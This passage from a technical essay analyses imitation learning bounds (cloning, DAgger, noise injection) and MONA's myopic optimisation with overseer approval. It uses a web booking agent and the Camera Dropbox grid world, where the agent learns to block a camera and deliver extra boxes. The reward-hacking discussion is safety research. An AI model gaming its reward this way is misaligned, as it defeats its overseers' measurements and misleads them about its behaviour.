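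The comparison of 25 with 1 assumes a 1% error rate for both methods, but cloning's rate is measured on the expert's states and DAgger's on the learner's own states, which may be harder. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, point out that a robot that has reached a bad state through its own errors may need complicated manoeuvres that no clean demonstration requires. They also construct a case in which cloning converges to the best policy while DAgger may not. In the 50-step example with $u=2$, however, DAgger's error rate would have to reach 25% before its bound was as bad as cloning's at 1%.

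DAgger also has to bring $\varepsilon$ down. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning*, restate its guarantee in a form that shows what more rounds can achieve. If trainers pick one of the $N$ policies from the $N$ rounds at random, its expected extra cost is at most

$$uT\left(\varepsilon_{\text{best}}+\frac{\text{Reg}(N)}{N}\right)$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{best}}$ is the lowest average disagreement with the expert that any single available policy could achieve on the states from all rounds. The *regret*, $\text{Reg}(N)$, is the total by which the policies actually used did worse than that. With a suitable learning algorithm, the regret per round shrinks towards zero, but $\varepsilon_{\text{best}}$ stays above zero if the model is too simple to copy the expert. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, cautions that the bound depends on these assumptions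 and does not guarantee performance from a fixed amount of data.

### When plain imitation is enough

Later work found that cloning often does better than $T^2\varepsilon$ suggests. Rajaraman and colleagues noticed that cloning copies the expert perfectly after a single demonstration on the example Ross and Bagnell used to show quadratic growth. In that example, a policy with a small error rate can fail badly, but cloning would not produce that policy.

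They also proved that in the worst case no method avoids quadratic growth in error for a given number of attempts, even if it can query the expert throughout. The tasks in their proof contain rare states where the learner has no information about what to do and, with substantial probability, fails the rest of the task. Mistakes in those states are as hard to recover from as possible, so the result is consistent with DAgger's advantage on tasks where mistakes are easy to recover from.

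Spencer and colleagues sort imitation problems into three regimes. In the *easy* regime, the model can represent the expert's policy exactly, so enough demonstrations reduce the error to zero, leaving none to compound. They found that several popular benchmarks were in this regime and that plain cloning solved them well. In the *hard* regime, the model can't copy the expert exactly, and the agent reaches states the expert never visits. Quadratic growth in error is then unavoidable unless someone can ask the expert what to do in those states.

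The *Goldilocks* regime lies between these: the model is still imperfect, but the expert occasionally visits every state the agent reaches. If the agent visits any state at most $C$ times as often as the expert does, cloning's extra cost is at most the smaller of $CuT\varepsilon$ and $T^2\varepsilon$. For example, if real customers sometimes open the menu by accident and go back, and the agent opens it at most five times as often, the bound for the 50-step task is 5. Demonstrations that include a few natural slips are therefore more useful than flawless ones. Spencer and colleagues propose using a simulator to work out which states the agent reaches and then correcting for the difference, which removes the factor $C$ without asking the expert any new questions.

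Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, went further for the easy regime. They studied cloning with the *logarithmic loss*, which penalises a policy heavily for giving the expert's step a low probability. Language models normally train with the same loss. Instead of the average error per step, they bounded the probability that the policy departs from the expert anywhere in an attempt. With $n$ demonstrations from an expert who always takes the same step in the same state, that probability is of the order of

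$$\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the model could represent. The task's length does not appear in it. A departure can spoil at most $T$ steps, so the expected cost grows in proportion to $T$, not $T^2$. If the only reward is 1 for a completed booking, a departure costs at most 1 and length drops out altogether. Foster and colleagues confirmed this in a simulated walking task of 50 to 500 steps and in an Atari game, where longer tasks did not widen the gap between the policy and the expert.

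They also proved that querying the expert during training cannot improve on this guarantee without further assumptions about the set of policies. The result requires a policy that applies the same rule at every step and a model that can represent the expert. If the expert chooses steps at random, quadratic growth can return unless a condition similar to recoverability holds.

An experiment by Laskey and colleagues is consistent with this. In 100 randomly generated grid worlds, DAgger beat cloning when the policy was a simple linear classifier that couldn't represent the expert. The two methods performed equally well when the policy was a deep decision tree that could represent the expert.

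Web agents may fall outside the easy regime even though large language models can represent a great deal, because a small model may have to copy a larger one, or a person who knows things that aren't on the screen. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that, in such cases, training on the logarithmic loss can select a policy whose error grows with sequence length, even when another available policy stays close to the expert over the whole sequence. No objective that adds up a loss for each step fully avoids this problem, including those used in interactive methods like DAgger. A statistically better method exists, but it is impractical to compute.

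### Exponential growth when actions are continuous

A web agent can match an expert's action exactly by clicking the same link, but a robot arm chooses a position or force from a continuous range and can only approximate the expert's choice. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that small deviations can grow exponentially in the continuous case. For example, a deviation of 0.01 mm that grows by 20% per step reaches about 9 cm after 50 steps.

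This can happen even in a stable system, where disturbances die out if nobody reacts to them. The proof uses two systems that can't be distinguished from the demonstrations alone. They need different corrections, and a policy that imitates the expert well enough on the demonstrations will destabilise at least one of them. For stable systems, the result covers smooth policies that react only to the current state, possibly with fixed random noise. If the system is unstable, no method that relies only on ordinary demonstrations can avoid exponential error growth. But plain cloning is enough if the expert's attempts are already sufficiently varied.

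*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses two remedies that roboticists already use. In *action chunking*, the policy chooses several actions at once and carries them all out before taking a new observation. In a stable system, this gives small disturbances time to fade before the policy can react badly to them. In *noise injection*, the trainers disturb some of the expert's movements during a demonstration and record the expert's corrections. Noise injection also works in unstable systems if the expert can stabilise them.

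DAgger's repeated rounds may not be essential. Zhang and colleagues show that injecting noise of a fixed size can supply the missing corrections without anyone running the learner first. In one simulated running task, noise injection matched more elaborate interactive methods. In a humanoid task, DAgger sometimes did worse, partly because its early policies produced poor attempts.

*Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) adds noise to a version of DAgger in which a person steps in when the robot struggles. As the policy improves, it needs practice with smaller mistakes. In a simulated reaching task, the best noise level fell to about a quarter of its first-round value by the fourth round, and large noise reduced success in the late rounds.

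The results on exponential error growth have little bearing on clicking links. Even if an agent chooses screen coordinates, it can be a few pixels off and still hit the right button, which removes the error. But noise injection does apply to these tasks. A trainer could insert a wrong click halfway through a person's booking and record how the person recovers.

### What DAgger can't remove

All these bounds measure how well the policy copies the expert, so they say nothing about whether the expert is right. Let $\varepsilon$ now be the rate at which the policy differs from the answer it would learn from unlimited training on the expert's answers, and let $\eta$ be the rate at which that answer is itself wrong. Both rates refer to the states the policy visits. The policy can take a wrong step only if one of these two things has happened, so its extra cost compared with a policy that always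 takes the right step is at most

$$uT(\varepsilon+\eta)$$

DAgger reduces $\varepsilon$ by collecting answers in the states the policy reaches. With $u=2$, $T=50$, $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\eta=0.02$, the bound is 7. Perfect imitation would lower it to 2, and further rounds of DAgger would not lower it any more.

Asking the trainers several times about each page and taking the majority answer lowers the floor $\eta$ if their mistakes are independent, but not if the same mistakes recur each time. With two options on each page and independent errors in 20% of answers, the majority of five answers is wrong on about 5.8% of pages, which adds 5.8 to the bound. Fifteen answers per page reduce that addition to about 0.4.

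Independent errors also keep the measured error rate above zero. If 20% of the recorded answers are wrong, a perfect policy will still disagree with 20% of them. If trainers used that figure as $\varepsilon$ in $uT\varepsilon$, with $uT = 100$, they would get a bound of 20 for a policy that makes no mistakes.

In their grid worlds, Laskey and colleagues replaced the expert's label with a random one 30% of the time. Both cloning and DAgger needed more data but eventually matched the expert. The noise affected only the recorded labels. Demonstrations become much less useful when the expert also acts on its mistakes. For example, an expert who is right 80% of the time completes 50 steps without a mistake in only about one attempt in 70,000.

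Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023) proved in *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* that, in some tasks of $T$ steps, any method that learns only from noisy demonstrations needs on the order of $2^T$ attempts, even though the expert clearly favours the right step in every state. For 50 steps, that is about a million billion attempts. An interactive method avoids this exponential growth because it can ask the expert about the states it needs and average the answers. Asking the expert therefore helps with noise as well as covariate shift, provided the answers are right more often than not.

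Their result also requires the expert to be confident in the states that a noise-free expert would visit, but allows it to be unsure elsewhere. The learner can then do well by learning to stay on the expert's route. A recovering agent has already left that route, so it has no assurance of good advice when it needs it.

### Where approval differs from DAgger

The bound $uT\varepsilon$ applies to any policy, however it was trained. If approval training produces a booking agent that makes a wrong click 1% of the time on the pages it reaches, and each wrong click wastes two steps, the agent wastes about one step in a 50-step task, which makes it the somewhat inefficient agent Shah describes. The proof that training will bring $\varepsilon$ down to 1% does not apply to approval training.

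Approval training shares DAgger's main advantage, because the overseer scores steps in states the agent has reached. An agent that opens the menu during training gets judgements about what to do on the menu page, so it avoids the cloned Mario's problem. However, reinforcement learning often updates the policy only on its latest attempts. If the agent stops opening the menu, it also stops practising how to leave it, whereas DAgger keeps the old answers in its training data.

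The overseer's answers also contain less information than a DAgger expert's. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the DAgger expert as answering two questions: whether they agree with the learner's action and, if not, what it should have done. The overseer answers only the first. On a page with 20 wrong links and one right one, a DAgger expert names the right link immediately. An agent that tries the links in random order, without repeating any, collects ten rejections on average before its first approval. If the agent goes back from the menu page only once in a thousand visits, it will take about a thousand visits to discover that the overseer approves of going back.

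Sekhari and colleagues analyse a version of their problem in which the learner finds out only whether its choice matched the expert's. In the worst case, the difficulty of learning grows with the square root of the number of options. The guarantee improves if the learner can also ask about a second option without carrying it out. For approval training, this suggests having the overseer also score an alternative the agent didn't choose, such as "go back". The proofs cover only isolated decisions, not sequences in which one choice leads to the next.

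One advantage of approval is that an overseer may recognise a good step they wouldn't have thought of. A graded score can also count a serious mistake more heavily than a harmless one, while basic DAgger treats every disagreement alike.

### When the overseer is on unfamiliar ground

Covariate shift can also affect the overseer's judgement. Sekhari and colleagues give the example of a human driver, who can confidently say what to do in ordinary traffic but not necessarily in an emergency they have rarely faced. DAgger takes the learner into such situations and relies on the human's answers there.

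In a pilot study by Laskey and colleagues, ten people each taught a robot to separate one object from a cluster, both by steering it themselves and by correcting its attempts afterwards, as in DAgger. After 60 attempts, the robot succeeded 60% of the time when taught by steering and 40% when taught by correction. The corrections were often inconsistent, and the participants seemed to struggle to say what the robot should have done without seeing the effect of their advice.

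In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) expected a similar problem in driving, because a person who labels actions without controlling the car doesn't feel how it responds. They let the expert take over when the policy drove poorly, and the resulting policy did better than those trained with ordinary DAgger or behavioral cloning.

These warnings apply indirectly to web agents. The overseer of a web agent has time to think before each step, and approving a click is easier than choosing a joystick movement. But the overseer still has to predict where a click will lead, and a half-completed form with the wrong date may be as unfamiliar to them as to the agent.

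Suppose the overseer persistently prefers a wrong step in 1% of ordinary states and in 20% of states that follow a mistake, and the agent learns these preferences exactly. If the agent spends 5% of its steps in states that follow a mistake, about 2% of all its steps are wrong. If it spends half its steps there, 10.5% are wrong. The overseer's bad judgements can keep the agent in those states longer, so someone who measures errors only in ordinary states may miss the problem.

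When an approval model stands in for the human, trainers can apply DAgger's loop to that model by having people rejudge the current agent's steps, then retraining the model on both the old and new judgements. People needn't label every page. *Physical AI* describes a robot method, ThriftyDAgger, in which a human helps only when several copies of the policy disagree or the task seems likely to fail. Pages that meet these conditions may also be the ones people judge least reliably, so the extra labels help only if the people giving them have enough time and information to work out what the agent should do next.

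## How good far-sighted approval has to be

MONA's overseer gives each click a graded score instead of only approving or rejecting it, so the size of an error matters as well as whether there is one. Slightly overrating "Menu" may change nothing, or it may put "Menu" ahead of "Book". We need to define a correct score before we can work out how accurate the scores must be.

### Scoring a step by imagining a handover

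In the theoretical appendix to their paper, Farquhar and colleagues define the correct approval for a step as the reward still to come if the overseer took over straight after it and finished the task. Let $V(s)$ be the expected total reward when the overseer works alone from state $s$. The full score for step $a$ in state $s$ is then

$$Q(s,a)=r^{I}(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big]$$

where $s'$ is the state that the step leads to. The first term is the immediate reward and the second is the approval. The overseer has to forecast the second term, because approval under MONA may not depend on how the attempt actually turns out.

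Suppose a booking is worth 1 and each click subtracts 0.01. The overseer habitually reads the menu before booking, so on their own they need five clicks, for a total of 0.95. If the agent clicks "Menu" and the overseer then takes over, the total is still 0.95. If the agent clicks "Book", the overseer only has to pick a time and confirm, and the total is 0.97. With exact scores, the agent learns to click "Book", although the overseer would have clicked "Menu".

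Farquhar and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If the approval is exact and training finds the highest-scoring step in every state, the agent earns at least as much as the overseer on average. The handover argument for DAgger also explains why. If the agent takes one step and the overseer does the rest, the total can't be worse than the overseer's own, because the agent could have picked the overseer's step and would choose another only if it scored at least as well. The same reasoning applies each time the handover moves one step later, until the agent does the whole task.

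A companion theorem covers an overseer who already does the task in the best possible way. Exact approval then makes the agent optimal too, because in each state it picks the step with the highest total of immediate reward and best achievable future reward. In principle, myopic optimisation therefore loses no reward if the overseer's forecasts are perfect.

Under these theorems, the overseer's bad habits do no harm if the overseer forecasts their consequences correctly. A policy cloned from this overseer would copy the habit of reading the menu before every booking. Farquhar and colleagues describe imitation as a "0-step" improvement on the expert and MONA as a one-step improvement.

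An agent that improves on its overseer by one step can still miss a good route. Suppose the site has an "Express" link to a page where a single unlabelled icon makes the booking. The overseer doesn't know what the icon does and would go back. The exact score for "Express" assumes that the overseer takes over on arrival, so the score is low and the agent won't click the link. If the agent did reach the page, it would learn to press the icon, since the exact score for that step reflects the finished booking.

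The theorems also assume that the overseer answers this question. Farquhar and colleagues expect that developers will often do better by asking how useful a step is if *the agent* carries on, because people can judge many plans that they couldn't carry out themselves. These scores allow more ambitious plans, but the guarantee no longer applies, and the overseer has to guess how competent the agent will be later in the attempt.

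### How small errors add up

Real forecasts are never exact. Suppose training uses a score $\hat Q(s,a)$ that is always within $d$ of the true $Q(s,a)$. (This $d$ is an error in a score, not the number of remaining steps $d(s)$ from the first section.) The agent picks the step $a$ with the highest $\hat Q$. Let $a^*$ be the step the overseer would have taken. Then

$$Q(s,a)\;\ge\;\hat Q(s,a)-d\;\ge\;\hat Q(s,a^*)-d\;\ge\;Q(s,a^*)-2d$$

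The outer inequalities hold because no score is off by more than $d$, and the middle one holds because the agent chose $a$ over $a^*$. In the worst case, the overseer overrates the agent's step by $d$ and underrates their own by $d$, so a single choice can lose up to $2d$ compared with what the overseer would have achieved.

To get from one choice to a whole task, we need the *performance difference lemma*, a standard result in reinforcement learning. Let $V^{\pi}(s_1)$ be what the agent earns on average from the starting state $s_1$. The lemma states that

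$$V^{\pi}(s_1)-V(s_1)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t)\big]$$

where the expectation runs over the states and steps that the agent itself produces. On average, each term on the right equals $r^I_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$. When we add the terms up, every $V$ between the start and the end appears once with a plus and once with a minus and cancels. Nothing is left to earn after the last step, so what remains is the agent's total reward minus $V(s_1)$, which is the left-hand side.

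Since $V(s_t)$ is the value of the overseer's own step, each term is at least $-2d$. The agent's total loss relative to the overseer is therefore at most

$$2dT$$

This bound grows in proportion to the length of the task, like DAgger's bound and unlike the quadratic bound for cloning. Even so, for a 50-step task worth 1, with scores that are never off by more than 0.01, the bound is $2\times0.01\times50=1$, so the agent may fail every time. To guarantee that the agent loses no more than a tenth of the task's worth, every score would have to be accurate to 0.001. For a 500-step task, every score would have to be accurate to 0.0001, or a hundredth of a percentage point, and no person can forecast a chance of success that precisely.

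The worst case can happen. Suppose the restaurant is filling up, and each wasted click lowers the chance of getting a table by two percentage points. On the home page, "Book" is truly worth 1.00 and browsing is worth 0.98, but the overseer rates both at 0.99, so an agent that breaks ties in favour of browsing will browse. If the overseer makes the same mistake on every page, the chance of a table falls to zero after 50 clicks, although no score is off by more than 0.01.

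Averaging repeated judgements would remove an independent error of this size, so $d$ describes the error that remains. Specifically, it is the largest remaining error, which is usually much bigger than the typical one. For a task with 1,000 different scores and normally distributed errors, the largest error will be about 3.4 times the standard deviation, so keeping every error within 0.01 requires a standard deviation of about 0.003.

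The overseer's errors matter only when they differ between options. If the overseer overrates every option on a page by 0.3, the ranking doesn't change and the agent makes the same choice. The agent can also recover some of its losses in states where it improves on the overseer, as it did by skipping the menu.

### Tasks in which a large error is harmless

The bound is far too pessimistic for some tasks. Suppose nothing on the restaurant's site depends on chance, a booking is worth 1, and clicks carry no penalty within the 50-step limit. The true value of a state is then 1 if the overseer could still finish the booking in time and 0 otherwise. If every score is within $d$ of the true value and $d$ is below one half, a step that keeps the booking possible always scores higher than one that rules it out. The agent therefore never rules out the booking, so it always succeeds.

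The agent may take a long time to succeed. "Menu" and "Book" have the same value while there is plenty of time, so the smallest error can send the agent to the menu. It may wander around the site for 47 steps and then book the table in the last three. This agent is an extreme version of the inefficient one Shah described, and it requires only crude forecasts.

The forecasts do have to account for the number of steps left. An overseer who forgets the limit will rate looking at the menu again at nearly 1 when only three steps remain, although its true value is 0. An error that large at that point loses the task. An agent trained on such scores can go back and forth between the home page and the menu until it runs out of steps, even if the overseer scored every earlier step accurately.

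Whether the agent can recover from small overseer errors therefore depends on how the task loses value. If each step either leaves the task achievable or makes it impossible, the overseer only has to tell those two cases apart in every state the agent reaches. But when the task loses value gradually, as it does while tables are selling out, the overseer has to notice differences too small for most people to judge.

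### Looking further ahead instead

Developers who can't improve the forecasts can lengthen the optimisation horizon. In a variant of MONA that Farquhar and colleagues describe, training adds up the real rewards over the next $M$ steps and uses approval only for what comes after them. Suppose the agent chooses a block of $M$ steps at a time and carries it out as planned. The argument above then allows a loss of $2d$ per block instead of per step, and a task of $T$ steps contains $T/M$ blocks, so the bound becomes

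$$\frac{2dT}{M}$$

With $T=50$, $d=0.01$ and $M=10$, the agent loses at most 0.1 instead of 1. It needs fewer forecasts because it learns more from what actually happens.

But the bound counts reward as the environment measures it, and MONA was designed to avoid trusting that measurement over many steps. An agent with a horizon of ten can learn any reward hack whose preparation and payoff fit into ten steps. A longer horizon therefore makes the agent rely less on the overseer's forecasts and more on the reward being right.

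Farquhar and colleagues treat this as a rule of thumb. They construct a three-step problem in which an agent with a horizon of one happens to take the best route and earns 91, while an agent with a horizon of two takes the other route and earns −91. Similarly, an agent might happen to carry out the first half of a long reward hack because that half looks good by itself, and then need only a short horizon to complete it. They consider such accidents much less dangerous than deliberate optimisation towards a hack. They also describe the dynamics as hard to predict when the agent replans at every step, because its future choices then affect the reward it can expect within the horizon.

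### Adding noise to perfect approval in Camera Dropbox

MONA's two experiments with language models offer little evidence about how errors accumulate, because both tasks had only two steps and the bound on the loss is just $4d$. The approval was incomplete in both experiments, and Farquhar and colleagues conclude that it need not be perfect. In the loan experiment, they once accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the results stayed qualitatively the same. The model rarely mentioned nationality to begin with, so the quality of this approval can't have mattered much.

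Experiments in Camera Dropbox, a small grid-world game, varied the quality of approval directly. The standard version has a 4×4 grid with two boxes and a hole in the bottom left corner. The agent earns 1 for every box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step, and an attempt lasts at most 50 steps. A camera looks along the bottom row and ends the attempt when it sees a box go in. The designers want the agent to deliver one box. The reward hack is to block the camera's view with one box and then push both boxes into the hole.

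To simulate an overseer, Farquhar and colleagues defined an ideal reward that gives 1 for the first box and −1 for each further box. They calculated the best policy for that reward and worked out its value in every state, which is exactly the kind of forecast the theorems require. Then they added normally distributed noise with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0, 0.3, 0.4 or 0.9 and used the result as approval. For each noise level, they varied the optimisation horizon up to the full 50 steps. They presented the results as graphs of how often the agent delivered no box, one box or two boxes, with these patterns:

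| Approval | Horizon of one | Longer horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Agent delivers one box, as intended | Agent increasingly blocks the camera and delivers two |
| Noisy | Intended behaviour becomes less consistent as noise grows | Good performance returns, but at a longer horizon the noisier the approval; hacking becomes more likely |
| None | Too short to solve the task | Agent can solve the task, and hacks less than with very noisy approval ($\sigma=0.9$) |

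Even with a lot of noise, there was a horizon at which the agent did well without hacking. But very noisy approval made hacking more common than giving the agent no approval, probably because the noise inflated approval for some of the states in which a box blocks the camera.

Farquhar and colleagues' experiment is best read as a test of persistent errors that follow no pattern. It did not test independent slips, or a shared misconception such as the belief that a sensible customer reads the menu first. They write that they added the noise to the value function and used the result as the approval function. That implies that they drew each error once and kept it, although they don't say so outright. They also calculated the agents' policies with *value iteration*, which works backwards through a table of states and needs no trial and error. This procedure involves no repeated judgments of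 the same step, so the errors don't average out.

It is less clear whether a square keeps the same error throughout an attempt. Value iteration with a time limit can store a separate value for each number of steps remaining, and each value may have received its own noise. If the error depends only on the square, the agent can get stuck moving between two overrated neighbouring squares. If the error also depends on the time, the agent is more likely to wander.

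### Why modest noise hides small mistakes

A horizon of one works poorly with imprecise approval because the noise is much larger than the difference in score between right and wrong moves. A step away from the goal wastes that step and another to return, so if the approval includes the step penalty, the wrong move scores only 0.02 less than the right one. With a standard deviation of 0.3 on each score, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of $0.3\sqrt2\approx0.42$. The right move then scores higher only about 52% of the time. For it to score higher 95% of the time, the noise would have to be about 35 times smaller.

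Serious mistakes are much easier to detect. Suppose 40 steps remain, the agent needs ten of them to deliver a box, and a careless push would wedge the boxes where it can no longer deliver either. The good state is worth about 0.9, and the dead end is worth −0.4 because the step penalty keeps adding up, so the gap is 1.3. The careless push outscores a good move about 0.1% of the time at $\sigma=0.3$ and about 15% of the time at $\sigma=0.9$.

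By this calculation, moderate noise mostly produces an agent that wanders, and heavy noise produces one that also makes mistakes it can't recover from. The wandering agent can fail too, because once there is no time to spare, a wasted step means it misses the deadline. Approval that takes the deadline into account becomes more informative at that point, because the gap in approval between right and wrong moves grows from 0.02 to about 1. But the agent then has to get every remaining move right, and with several wrong moves available at each step, even a small error rate can make it fail.

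A longer horizon helps because, when the hole lies within it, the agent can learn from the actual reward of 1 for delivering a box instead of comparing noisy forecasts that differ by 0.02.

### How wide the safe range of horizons is

In Camera Dropbox, a developer wants a horizon long enough for the agent to deliver one box but too short for it to block the camera and deliver two. The width of this range depends on the game. Farquhar and colleagues enlarged the grid in stages from 4×4 to 7×7 and found that both the intended behaviour and the hack needed a longer horizon. The overall pattern stayed the same, so a longer task doesn't by itself widen this range.

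Making only the hack harder widens the range of horizons at which the agent does well without learning the hack. In another version with four semi-transparent boxes, the agent had to place one, two or three of them in front of the camera to block it. The more boxes the hack required, the longer the horizon could be before the agent learned it. Noisy approval raises the lower end of the range, because the agent needs a longer horizon to do well, and an easy hack lowers the upper end.

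The experimenters knew what the hack was and could count how often it happened. Developers of a web agent usually wouldn't know either, and Farquhar and colleagues advise them to estimate conservatively how complicated the hack might be. If the overseer's scores are also poor, a conservative horizon may be too short for the agent to complete its task. Only better forecasts would solve this without bringing back the risk of reward hacking, which is why the results with learned approval matter.

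### Replacing the calculated overseer with a learned one

Training a neural network by trial and error adds another source of failure. Farquhar and colleagues trained one in Camera Dropbox with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, using noise-free approval. In the best of three runs, the MONA agent learned to deliver one box. When training started from a policy that always blocked the camera, the agent unlearned the habit in about as many steps as it had needed to learn the task from scratch. Accurate approval can therefore correct a policy's existing bad behaviour if training runs long enough.

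For the same game and algorithm, Heath built his learned overseer from two simple classifiers trained on sampled steps. One estimated the probability that an attempt would end in the intended behaviour, and the other the probability that it would end in a hack. The approval was the first probability minus the second. Even perfect classifiers would reflect how the sampled attempts tended to end, which may differ from how a competent overseer would finish the task.

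The best version used 512 training examples and a horizon of one. The agent it produced never hacked its reward, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under exact approval. Heath took the 99.9% figure from data that Google DeepMind had released with the original paper. In the same data, ordinary reinforcement learning led to the intended behaviour in 7.7% of attempts and to reward hacking in 91.5%.

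The agent seems to have made little progress in most attempts. Heath reports an average true return of −0.363. If that figure includes the penalty of 0.01 per step, an attempt that reaches the step limit without delivering a box scores −0.5. The average would then be consistent with an agent that ran out of time in nearly nine out of ten attempts and took about 35 steps when it succeeded. That is a lot of wandering for a 4×4 grid, as one would expect if the approval was too imprecise to distinguish progress from detours.

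We would also expect this result from an agent that had barely begun to learn. Its 1,536 training steps cover only about 31 attempts if each runs to the limit. The original training lasted a million steps according to Heath, which is about 650 times longer. The graphs in the MONA paper extend to 300,000 steps, which is about 200 times longer. Heath also changed the network and the way training scaled the rewards. He ran most settings only once, so another random starting point might have given a noticeably different figure.

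The absence of hacking is just as ambiguous. Heath tried horizons of one and four, with training runs of 768 to 3,072 steps, and none of the agents with learned approval returned to frequent hacking. But an agent that seldom gets one box into the hole has little chance to get two in. Heath points out that the classifiers may have been too weak to teach the agent anything coherent, good or bad.

Training with exact approval for the same 1,536 steps, over many random seeds, would show how much of the gap comes from the short training. If that agent also reached only about 12%, the learned overseer's errors would explain little of the gap. Training with the learned overseer for a million steps would show whether the agent learns the task, keeps wandering, or finds the states that the classifiers overrate.

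## How an agent gets back on course after a wrong step

Heath's agent mostly wandered around a small grid, and Shah's sometimes clicked the wrong link. Whether such an agent finishes its task depends largely on what it does after the wrong step. A simple model, which extends the restaurant example with made-up numbers, makes this easier to work out.

### A model of wrong turns

Suppose a task needs $n$ right steps. On the direct route, the agent takes a wrong step with probability $e$ and then needs one step to undo it, such as going back from the menu. While off the route, it errs with probability $f$, and each new mistake requires another step back. An agent that clicks from the menu to the wine list has to go back twice. A share $h$ of all mistakes leads to dead ends. For now, we assume that mistakes are independent and that there is no step limit.

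Let $y$ be the probability that an agent off the route ever regains one step, for instance by getting from the wine list back to the menu. It may do so immediately, with probability $1-f$. Or it may make another recoverable mistake, with probability $f(1-h)$, and then it has two steps to regain, each with probability $y$. Therefore

$$y=(1-f)+f(1-h)y^2$$

This equation has two solutions, and the smaller one is the probability we want. On the route, let $x$ be the probability that the agent eventually completes the next step of the task. It either takes the right step straight away or makes a recoverable mistake, gets back and tries again, so $x=(1-e)+e(1-h)yx$. Solving for $x$ gives

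$$x=\frac{1-e}{1-e(1-h)y}$$

and the agent completes the whole task with probability $x^n$.

If the agent can't recover at all, this probability is $(1-e)^n$. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula to show how strongly the length of task a model can complete depends on its accuracy per step. With $e$ at 10%, the agent completes 73% of three-click bookings but only 0.5% of 50-step tasks. Recovery changes the result for 50 steps dramatically:

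| Errors on the route ($e$) | Errors off the route ($f$) | Dead ends among errors ($h$) | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No recovery | – | 0.5% |
| 10% | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 10% | 5% | 73% |
| 10% | 10% | 50% | 6% |
| 10% | 60% | 0% | 16% |
| 60% | 10% | 0% | 100% |

With both error rates at 10% and no dead ends, the agent takes nine steps forward for every step back, a net gain of eight steps in ten. It therefore needs 62.5 steps on average to advance 50.

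Raising $f$ to 40% only slows this agent down, to about 83 steps. When $f$ is above 50%, an agent off the route is more likely to stray further than to come back, so it sometimes never returns. At 60%, the agent completes only 16% of its tasks, although it still errs on just 10% of its steps along the route.

The agent in the last row has these two error rates reversed. It takes 219 steps on average, 39% of them wrong, but it always finishes. By contrast, an agent that errs on only 10% of its steps completes 6% of its tasks if half of its mistakes are dead ends. An agent's average error rate is therefore a poor guide to whether it will finish. Its error rate off the route and the share of its mistakes that are dead ends matter more.

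Even rare dead ends can cause many failures in a long task. With both error rates at 10%, an attempt that runs to completion contains about six mistakes. If each mistake has a 5% chance of being a dead end, roughly a quarter of attempts fail. Halving both error rates would raise the success rate from 73% to 87%, and halving the share of mistakes that are dead ends would raise it to 86%.

### How well agents do off the route

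A benchmark that reports only how many tasks an agent completes can't separate $e$ from $f$. *UndoBench* (2026) makes a similar criticism and tests recovery separately from competence at the task. But its 36 fault scenarios involve software that fails mid-operation, so they don't show how agents deal with their own mistakes.

In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents recover from a wrong step. They collected failed runs by agents on desktop tasks, and experts found the step where each run went wrong and corrected any unrelated earlier mistakes. The researchers then replayed each run past the wrong step and let an agent take over. Qwen3-VL-Plus completed 46.1% of the tasks when it took over one step after the mistake and 33.5% when it took over five steps after it. All twelve models tested did worse from the later starting point.

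In the model above, an agent with no dead ends and $f$ below one half would do equally well from both points but take longer from the second. If each of the four extra steps needed undoing, Qwen3-VL-Plus's results would imply a $y$ of about 0.92. That could mean that it errs on 52% of its steps off the route and never meets a dead end, or that it errs on only 10% of them but 73% of those mistakes are dead ends. The limit of 50 steps per run may also explain some of the decline. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to judge each step after the takeover and check whether the task was still possible.

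An agent can notice a mistake and still fail to correct it. Bu and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 recognised the mistake immediately in 34% of cases, whether it worked alone or passed its plans to a second model that located the right place to click. Five steps after the mistake, the pair completed 29.1% of the tasks and GPT-5.1 alone completed 11.2%. They also found that mistakes in planning, or in judging how much of the task was done, were much harder to recover from than a badly aimed click.

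In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents return to the point where they left the route. They replayed part of an agent's own successful run, steered it off course and then let it continue. They counted a return only if the screen matched the earlier one and the rest of the original run, replayed from there, still completed the task. EvoCUA-32B, the strongest open model they tested, returned less than 1% of the time on average. Telling the models to go back raised the return rate by about 18 percentage points on average, so some of them could return but didn't try to unless told.

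An agent can also finish by working around a mistake, so these low rates don't mean that $f$ is close to one. Still, the models with extra training on computer tasks gained less from the instruction than general-purpose models did. Bang and colleagues suspect that training on runs that only move forward weakens the ability to go back. We would expect this from covariate shift.

Too much practice at recovering can also do harm. Bu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 100,000 steps and varied the share in which the agent noticed or corrected a mistake. The model completed the most desktop tasks, 21.4%, when these steps made up 10% of the data. At 30%, it completed 14.8%, less than a model trained without any such steps. An agent trained on too many corrections may get better at leaving the menu page but also start going back from the booking form.

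### When the same mistake comes back

In the model, the agent's mistakes are independent. Suppose instead that the agent is always wrong on five of the 50 pages along its route and always right on the others. Its error rate on those 50 pages is still 10%, but it may never finish.

Suppose the restaurant's home page is one of the five because the overseer persistently preferred "Menu" there. If the policy looks only at the current page and always picks the step it rates highest, this error is enough to keep the agent moving between the home page and the menu forever, even if the overseer judged every other page correctly.

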